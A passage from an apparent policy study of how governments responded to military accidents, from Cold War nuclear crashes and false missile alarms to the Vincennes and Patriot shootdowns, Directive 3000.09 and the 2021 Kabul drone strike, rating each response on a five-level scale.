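The flights ended after a third accident. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard a B-52 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs. Once again the conventional explosives went off and spread plutonium. Greenland belonged to Denmark, whose official policy forbade nuclear weapons on its territory, and the crash came two days before a Danish general election. The Pentagon stopped carrying nuclear weapons on airborne alert almost at once. Arms Control Wonk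 (2013) points out that this was seven years after Goldsboro. Washington also assured Denmark that it would keep nuclear weapons out of Greenland.

The official explanations were a refuelling collision and a cabin fire, but fixing tanker procedures or cabin heating would not have satisfied Spain or Denmark, which objected to the weapons being there at all. The Pentagon could also give up the flights more easily in 1968 than in 1961, because it had about a thousand land-based missiles ready to fire and many others on submarines. McNamara had already wanted to end the flights to save money, and the Thule accident gave him a very good reason to do so. Ending them was a change of doctrine, which is level 2.

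### Sixteen years of warnings about one missile

After these crashes, officials required that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, across an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, be no greater than one in a million. A review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could calculate whether some weapons met this standard in a fire or a crash. Senior officials decided that because no weapon had exploded by accident, they could commission more studies and improve the arsenal gradually. This reasoning fits well with Scott Sagan's theory of organisations that treat a near-miss as proof of safety.

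In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia Laboratories, wrote that seven types of bomb and missile carried by aircraft needed to be modified or retired. According to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia official, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions". The National Security Archive (2022) published the history after a long declassification dispute. Sandia staff took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to their briefings, and defence officials reacted angrily because they saw it as criticism of how they managed the arsenal.

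The weapons that worried the engineers included a short-range missile on B-52s that stood fuelled and ready beside runways, where a fire could reach it. Its problems became a political matter only in 1989 and 1990, when Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the laboratories testified to Congress, and the Washington Post reported the story. The House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to review the safety of the whole arsenal. Their report, in December 1990, called for wider use of electrical safeguards, fire-resistant cores and explosives that would not go off in a fire or crash. By the end of that year the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had permanently banned the missile from bombers on alert in peacetime. The armed forces later retired the oldest designs.

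The engineering case had hardly changed since 1974, but outsiders now knew about it. The Cold War was also ending, which made withdrawing a weapon less of a military loss, and in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert anyway.

### False attacks on American screens

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, uses satellites to detect the heat of missile launches and radars to track the missiles in flight. In 1979 its computers combined this data and sent warnings to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

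UPI (2019) reported that early on 9 November 1979, analysts' monitors showed hundreds of incoming Soviet missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the same attack appeared at four command centres, so operators had no reason to suspect a local fault. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the satellites had detected nothing and that officials decided after six minutes that there was no attack.

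Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, later said that his military assistant, William Odom, woke him at 3 a.m. with a report of 250 missiles, and then reported 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

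Newspapers reported the incident within days, but their accounts were misleading. The New York Times' sources said the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, and reporters heard that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. In fact, software that simulated an attack had passed from a test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) records that NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for such tests, and that its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

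Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a secret message on 14 November. He called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be no errors in such matters. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, privately thought Moscow had reason to worry and that American officials had become complacent about false alarms. The Pentagon and Brzezinski's staff took charge of the reply, which described Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered that it had not meant to start an argument, and the exchange ended there. Washington also briefed its NATO allies, who were about to decide whether to accept new American missiles, to keep Moscow from using the alarm to raise doubts among them.

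A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the second set of alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the events for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD saw nothing on its own screens. The Strategic Air Command display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

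NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Within minutes, officers at every post concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and the displays differed between posts. On 6 June, engineers ran the equipment in the same way to find the fault. The error recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

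### How officials and critics interpreted the alarms

The two senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because trained people had correctly judged the data to be false. Congress's auditors at the GAO were less reassuring. They wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The disagreement is partly about what counts as a close call. Nobody came near ordering a launch, but each false alarm put bombers one step closer to taking off, and Soviet officers might have noticed and reacted.

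NORAD and Strategic Air Command made changes after the alarms, before either inquiry reported. NORAD stopped using the warning format for its line checks and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's warning with the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers. NORAD also got its separate test centre, at a cost of $16 million. Approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

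Much of the wider argument was about how the Pentagon bought computers. Hart and Goldwater complained that NORAD had to follow the same purchasing rules as an office that processed payroll. The GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms, and blamed poor procedures and inadequate software checks. A press report of the time, *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, attributed the failures to choosing the wrong computers in the 1960s. These were narrow readings that all treated better equipment as the answer.

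Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and that the country had to rely on the people who interpreted the data. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear command systems, questioned how far the country could rely on them. In the late 1970s, war plans had begun to include launching missiles while an attack was still on its way, which left people very little time to catch a mistake. Blair proposed taking missiles off high alert, but the government did not adopt his proposal.

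A few computer scientists drew a general lesson. In the 1980s, Alan Borning of the University of Washington used the NORAD alarms to argue that nobody could make such complex software reliable enough to decide questions of nuclear war. His argument came closest to a broad reading of these cases because it concerned the limits of software engineering, not one command's equipment. But his proposals were still about nuclear policy, and neither he nor the officials asked for rules on civilian software.

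The repairs didn't stop the errors. In 1985 the GAO reported that false events were continuing and that modern replacement computers would not be ready before 1992. In 1991 it found that the replacement would cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had told Congress.

### Petrov's alarm

The Soviet Union had a similar failure on 26 September 1983, at a much worse time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later said he doubted that a real attack would begin with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He could not have launched anything himself, but his report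 would have shaped what his superiors believed.

Investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile exhaust. Engineers corrected the system. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly, and he believed they wanted to avoid embarrassing the system's designers. Neither the public nor, as far as anyone knows, Western governments heard about the incident until a retired Soviet general described it in the 1990s. By then the Soviet Union, which might have learned something from it, had dissolved. The response was level 1.

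### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. No forces fired anything, but Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack. Yuri Andropov was leading the Soviet Union from a hospital bed at the time. In a 1981 speech, when he was head of the KGB, he had said that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

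Jones and Hoffman reported in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, citing American intelligence records, that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany stood ready day and night with nuclear weapons aboard during the exercise. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Germany, noticed unusual activity and decided against raising the alert level of his own forces, a step that might have confirmed Soviet fears.

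Historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war. A secret American estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. But a 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisory board, which stayed secret until 2015, concluded that relations might have been on a "hair trigger". Soviet documents indicate that some senior figures feared a first strike, to varying degrees. Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth because Soviet leaders never expected an attack that November. Loaded aircraft on alert are good evidence of military caution, but they don't establish what the Politburo believed.

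The effect on President Ronald Reagan is just as uncertain. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. The political scientist Beth Fischer has argued that the exercise helped to change his mind, but Jack Matlock, his adviser on Soviet affairs, held that the move towards talks was already being planned. The timing partly supports Matlock, because American intelligence agencies did not take the Soviet reaction seriously until 1984. Reagan had also been shaken in October by a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and by a briefing on American war plans. Able Archer was probably one influence among several, and serious arms control negotiations began only under Mikhail Gorbachev.

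### Agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements meant to prevent accidental war, in addition to the hotline. Accidents clearly contributed to only some of them.

The first agreement, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union on 30 September 1971, came out of the strategic arms talks. Each government promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to inform the other at once of an unexplained nuclear incident, or of unidentified objects on its warning systems, if there was a risk of war. The accidents at Palomares and Thule had made the problem familiar. But the negotiators also wanted something they could sign while they argued about missile numbers, and the agreement required neither country to give up a weapon. A 1976 protocol on emergency messages may have been entirely secret until 2013,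 according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). These agreements did little good in November 1979, when Brezhnev seems to have learned about the false alarm from the American press.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 has a much clearer connection to accidents. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed one another closely, pointed guns at one another and sometimes collided. An American destroyer, the Walker, scraped against two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea near an American aircraft carrier a year later. Washington proposed talks in 1968. The agreement required ships to keep clear of one another and signal their intentions, and it barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side. The two navies met every year to review complaints. Serious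 incidents became less common, and the meetings continued through the tensions of the early 1980s. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, which neither navy wanted to discuss.

The nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987 were offices in Washington and Moscow, linked by satellite, through which the governments notified each other of missile launches and later exchanged arms control data. Two senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had promoted the idea since the early 1980s because they worried that a third country or a terrorist might start a crisis. No single accident led to the centres, and in Kingdon's terms they are better described as a ready proposal that had to wait for friendlier leaders.

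The last case came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was a scientific rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything, since the rocket was soon heading away from Russia and relations with Washington were good.

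In 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to share warning data. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado in case the date change caused computer errors. In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Officials disagreed about taxes and liability for damage, and as relations worsened nobody in power had much reason to settle these questions. The Norwegian alarm was one reason for the plan, but Russia's ageing warning satellites and fear of the date change were at least as immediate.

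### The cases by level of response

| Case | Who knew at the time | How officials explained it | What changed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | The public knew of the crash, and a few officials knew how close the bomb came | The break-up pulled out the pins and the switch worked | Faster removal of the cords | 1 |
| Palomares, 1966 | The world, after some early secrecy | Collision during refuelling | Fewer alert flights, and a Spanish ban on nuclear overflights | 2, and 3 in Spain |
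| Thule, 1968 | The world | Cabin fire | End of nuclear-armed alert flights, and assurances to Denmark | 2 |
| Unsafe missile on alert bombers, 1974–90 | Specialists, until Congress and the press took it up | Disputed inside government | Ban on loading it in peacetime | 2 |
| NORAD test data, 1979 | The press within days, with important details missing | Wrong tape, later a fault in testing | Separate test centre | 1 |
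| NORAD chip, 1980 | The press within days | Failed chip and poor message design | New message format and new checks for duty officers | 1 and 2 |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | Soviet officers | Sunlight on clouds | Corrections to the satellite system | 1 |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Intelligence services, in part | Still disputed | Possibly some effect on Reagan | Uncertain |
| Naval collisions, 1960s | Both navies and the public | Dangerous manoeuvres | Incidents at Sea Agreement | 4 |
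| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The public, the next day | Notice did not reach radar crews | Plan for a joint centre | 4, on paper |

The agreements of 1971 and 1987 are missing because neither followed a particular event. Nothing here reached the nuclear equivalent of level 5.

### Publicity, cost and harm to other countries

Publicity explains part of the difference. The danger at Goldsboro stayed secret and led to a minor repair, while Palomares and Thule were world news and ended the airborne alert flights. The missile on alert bombers is better evidence of publicity's effect, because the weapon and the engineers' complaint about it stayed much the same for sixteen years, and officials acted when outsiders found out. But newspapers reported the NORAD false alarms within days, and those still led mostly to technical repairs. The press was told that a tape and a chip had caused them. Publicity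 seems to make officials act, but it doesn't determine how much they do.

How much money or military capability a remedy requires explains rather more. NORAD quickly changed a message format, which was cheap, but took more than a decade to replace its computers, which was expensive. Ending the alert flights would have seemed a serious sacrifice in 1961 but was a small one by 1968. The Incidents at Sea Agreement ended dangerous practices and left both fleets intact. An accident can also make an expense seem acceptable, since NORAD got the test centre only after the failure it could have prevented. Yet the joint warning centre was also cheap, and it never opened. A remedy that requires little is probably possible to adopt, but decision-makers still have to want it.

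Harm to another country gives someone outside the responsible organisation a reason to want change. Spain and Denmark controlled airspace and bases that Washington needed, so they could make demands that the people of North Carolina could not. Rivals have less of this leverage. Brezhnev's complaint in 1979 achieved nothing, and the Soviet Union had suffered no damage. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan, an incident the National Security Archive cites as a grave risk of wider conflict. India dismissed three officers, but the two countries do not seem to have signed any new agreement as a result. The naval collisions were different because each side's ships endangered the other's ships and crews, and both sides could expect more collisions every year.

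These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. Accidents abroad are harder to hide, so Palomares and Thule were both public and harmful to an ally. Mutual harm with an easy remedy is the best predictor of an agreement between rivals in this small group, and it also fits the hotline. A drone swarm that killed its own side's soldiers would cause no mutual harm. Automated ships or aircraft that repeatedly collided with a rival's might lead to an agreement like the one in 1972, but it would cover only how the machines behave near one another.

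### The cases nobody knows about

All of these comparisons rest on events that became public, sometimes decades later. Historians did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. Odom's call of October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile, was in official lists by 1980, but his "chilling" account of it came out in 2022. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of false data from its own equipment before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought such data appeared two or three times a year. In 1979, officers held 78 conferences to assess detections of possible threats to North America.

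Missing cases probably make responses to accidents look stronger than they usually are. An accident that changes a treaty or stops a bomber patrol leaves public traces, while one that ends with a replaced part and a classified report may leave none. The bias could sometimes run the other way, because governments can also keep agreements secret, as the 1976 protocol suggests. The bias most affects the test of publicity, which needs accidents that stayed secret for comparison, because the only ones available eventually became public.

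The record also comes mostly from the United States, where researchers can request government documents and sue to obtain them. Much less is known about Soviet accidents, and almost nothing about Chinese ones. No known accident has caused a nuclear explosion, and no government is known to have launched a missile in response to a false warning. Nobody can tell from this record how governments would respond to an accident that destroyed a city.

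## Accidents with automated weapons and mistaken strikes before 2026

In the nuclear false alarms, officers had several minutes to check a warning against other evidence, and they caught each error in time. Crews of air-defence weapons may have less than a minute. American crews who believed they were under attack shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly military aircraft in 2003.

These shootdowns are the closest precedents for a military AI accident, although the weapons' software followed rules written by engineers and did not use machine learning. The crew in 1988 fired despite correct data from its computer. The 2003 shootdowns happened after crews trusted a computer's mistaken identification of the aircraft.

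### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off on its regular route to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The Vincennes shot it down seven minutes after takeoff.

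Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry team used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct, second by second, what Aegis had recorded and displayed, and compared this with what the crew remembered. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

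The F-14 identification began with equipment that sends a radio query to an aircraft and displays the code the aircraft sends back. An operator selected the airliner as it took off and briefly saw a code that Iranian F-14s used. But the equipment didn't follow the airliner. For almost 90 seconds it kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far.

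The altitude error is harder to explain. Shortly before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The large screens in the command centre could not show altitude, so anyone who wanted to check it had to read a small display. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had one in front of him but did not look at it, because he trusted the men making the reports. He told Rogers that the aircraft was diving at the ship.

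Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the tapes and the testimony differed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person who is certain of what is happening unconsciously rejects information that doesn't fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft instead of its altitude.

The inquiry blamed people and stress mainly because the radar data were accurate. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported the same conclusion from leaks before the Pentagon published anything. That conclusion is fair for the radar but not for the whole system. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the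 query equipment follow the selected aircraft, so he evidently thought better design would have helped the crew. He also wrote that naval weapons could often react faster than sensors could evaluate a target, a problem that a calmer crew would not solve.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report that the aircraft was diving might have been pivotal, and he gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe also held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the fight at sea and letting an airliner fly into it. In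 1992 he acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

The navy worked on its displays, radio warnings and training, and funded years of research into how teams make decisions under stress. These responses were at levels 1 and 2 of the five-level scale. The United States and Iran made no agreement on how their forces should behave near each other. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families, in a settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice.

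### A Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this mode suited Safeguard because a country under nuclear attack would accept a very high risk of mistakes. But Patriot had to work in crowded skies, where its software was more likely to misidentify an aircraft.

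Patriot's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step. Soldiers reported some near-misses with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one, and the army became very confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of relying on automation in air defence and tried, without success, to persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious. The army then used less experienced crews and shortened their training.

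On the night of 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing its two crew. The battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft for a friendly code, received no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

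The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found no single cause. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists these contributory factors among others:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world. The board thought engineers should have based them on what Iraq was known to have.
- The army trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.
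- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the airmen no warning in the cockpit.

The board and the head of RAF Strike Command made recommendations about identification equipment, airspace planning and liaison with the Americans. British officials did not ask the US Army to stop using Patriot's automatic functions.

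### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted to check what the system reported before it could fire. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without shooting. On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, which he had forgotten or did not know, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which used its own radar for the last part of its flight, found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

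The standby order was a safety measure, but it created a new way to fire by mistake, as Charles Perrow had warned such measures could.

Accounts of the final step differ. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses in which the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without checking it independently. In Hawley's account, the order to ready the launchers was in effect the order to shoot. The difference affects whom to blame, because an operator who approved a bad recommendation can be accused of carelessness, while an officer who didn't know his order would launch a missile was mainly let down by his training and the system's design. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the army taught them.

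### What investigators said about automation

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defence, examined Patriot's performance in the war. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and crews learned to trust the software. That would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very small error rate could be expected to lead to a death.

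The panel recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted the military to fix its system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to do so. These are again level 1 and level 2 measures. The published summary is a few pages long, and the full report is classified.

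Hawley doubted that giving operators more control would be enough. In his experience, people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. Officials could say that a weapon was under "positive human control" when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He favoured much longer training based on difficult cases, and crews who stayed in the job long enough to become expert.

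The army accepted some of this. Trainees now learn to question the system, and their exercises include situations like those of 2003. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, that crews still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script. According to Brookings, Patriot crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the manual rule would protect a similar aircraft today only if the software classified it as an aircraft.

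The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations in Iraq, responded most quickly. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. The restriction did no military harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. Commanders would have found it much harder to keep the restriction under steady missile attack.

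### A gun in South Africa

On 12 October 2007, a computer-assisted anti-aircraft gun at the South African army's Lohatla training ground swung 90 degrees to the left and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring about 15. Reports differ on whether the burst lasted an eighth of a second or two seconds. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame. Four days after the accident, the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported the defence minister's statement that technicians had just finished repairing the gun.

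In January 2008, a board of inquiry attributed the accident to a mechanical failure where a selector lever met the gearbox that turned the gun, according to Semono (2008) in *Lekota*. Pins had sheared in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. The same fault had occurred in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army withdrew the guns, and the board recommended inspections, a safer design and new tests before the army accepted them again.

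Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reports that the police also ruled out software. Richard Young, a defence technology expert, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence, because stops that would have kept the gun from turning that far seemed to be missing. Outsiders could not easily check either explanation. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* shows that an opposition party was still demanding publication of the findings after Lindiwe Sisulu became defence minister.

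If the board was right, this was not a military AI accident, and the response was level 1. The case still shows that early reports blaming software can be unreliable. Anyone who had used the first reports in October 2007 to campaign for limits on AI would have had to account for the finding of a sheared pin the following January.

### How far the accidents shaped Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, clearly with accidents in mind as well as ethics. The department wrote that its guidelines were meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The F/A-18 was lost in much this way, since nobody had decided to shoot at anything. The directive's rules on testing, training and operator controls also cover weaknesses that Patriot had shown in 2003.

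Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, wrote the preface to Hawley's Patriot report and called its lessons vital for understanding the role of people and automation in lethal weapons. This is a more direct link, but he wrote the preface in 2017, so it is only modest evidence of what his group discussed before 2012.

The accidents do not explain why the United States issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. No recent disaster was in the news that year, and the kind of weapon that most worried critics did not yet exist. Officials seem to have acted because they expected much more capable machines. In John Kingdon's terms, the accidents probably influenced the policy stream but opened no policy window. The *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns to ban fully autonomous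 weapons, describes the directive as the first policy by any country on such weapons.

The directive also seems to exempt Aegis and Patriot, the weapons that had caused the accidents, from senior-level review when they are used defensively. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend ships and bases. The need for speed is a good military reason for it, but the Patriot crews of 2003 also mistakenly believed they were defending against fast missiles.

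Scharre told C4ISRNET (*When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons*, 2019) that the directive sets out a process for reviewing weapons but does not settle the Pentagon's overall policy on human control. Human Rights Watch thought the directive's 2023 update changed little and did not adequately address the ethical and legal concerns. Horowitz complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and commentators kept citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that the directive does not contain. After an accident, an official who made this mistake could reassure the public by citing a safeguard that did not exist.

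The directive is a national policy on autonomy in weapons, so it is a level 3 response. The Patriot shootdowns somewhat influenced its content but had little to do with why it was issued.

### Lessons for civilian software

Hawley wrote that developers of self-driving cars were repeating the army's mistake by expecting a driver who had stopped paying attention to take control quickly in an emergency. He had seen the same neglect of research in accidents with automated flight controls. He thought developers neglected it because they considered their technology so much better than older systems that the older experience no longer applied.

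His argument was about how people work with automation, not about the goals of advanced AI systems. He made it 14 years after the shootdowns, and it reached a narrow audience. None of the official inquiries recommended rules for civilian software. The research that followed the Vincennes spread outside the navy, for instance into team training for hospital staff, but it was also about how people work.

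Some civilians worried about AI later reclassified the Patriot shootdowns as AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI that began in 2020, lists both shootdowns and files The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under each, although that article was about a missile system with a poor reputation. Public interest in AI can change how people interpret an old accident, but the armed services had finished responding to these long before they were reclassified.

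### The Kabul strike and the civilian-harm plan

Mistaken strikes also happen without automated weapons. On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the military expected another attack. Analysts watched the car for about eight hours and concluded that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was loading explosives. He worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he was loading probably held water.

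General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 "righteous". On 10 September the New York Times published an investigation, based largely on security-camera footage and interviews, that contradicted the military's account. A week later the Pentagon admitted that it had killed civilians by mistake. The air force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law, and nobody was disciplined.

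No AI system is known to have contributed to the strike, so it falls outside the definition of a military AI accident. The human error was much the same as on the Vincennes. People who expected an attack interpreted harmless behaviour as part of one, and nobody with a different view was in a position to stop them.

The response was unusually broad. In January 2022, after more reporting on civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce them, and the Pentagon published the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* that August. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and advise commanders. It also placed specialists in the major commands, set common rules for investigating reports of civilian deaths, and called for measures to challenge mistaken assumptions before a strike. The department planned to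 add around 150 posts. Congress wrote the centre into law, and in 2023 the Pentagon issued a permanent instruction to carry out the policy.

This was a strong level 2 response for a reform that began with one strike. Some of it resembled level 3, since it had the force of law and department-wide policy, but it was not about AI. Journalists had shown that the Kabul error was part of a pattern, and Austin's plan addressed the pattern as well as the strike.

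The full reform lasted less than three years. In early 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the policy office that ran the programme and the new centre. Hegseth argued that the armed forces should focus on lethality and that restrictive rules had held soldiers back. By most accounts, only a small part of the staff remained a year later. The law still required a centre to exist, but could not make a defence secretary staff it properly or listen to its advice. Critics later named these cuts as a possible factor in the Minab strike.

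A changed missile display or a redesigned gearbox can survive a change of government because nobody gains by removing it. A doctrine reform needs staff, money and cooperative commanders, and a new secretary can take all of these away without changing the law. Thomas Birkland found a similar pattern in disaster policy, where a new administration closed Project Impact soon after it had proved useful. People in the civilian-harm programme also had trouble showing their successes, since a strike that a commander decides against leaves no public evidence. A similar office for military AI, created after an accident, would face this problem and would probably have fewer allies in the armed forces.

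### Whether any case passed level 3

| Case | Part the software played | What officials blamed | What changed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Tracked the airliner correctly | Stress, crew error and Iran | Displays, radio warnings and training | 1 and 2 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Broad criteria, training and failed identification equipment, among others | Identification equipment, firing rules and training | 1 and 2 |
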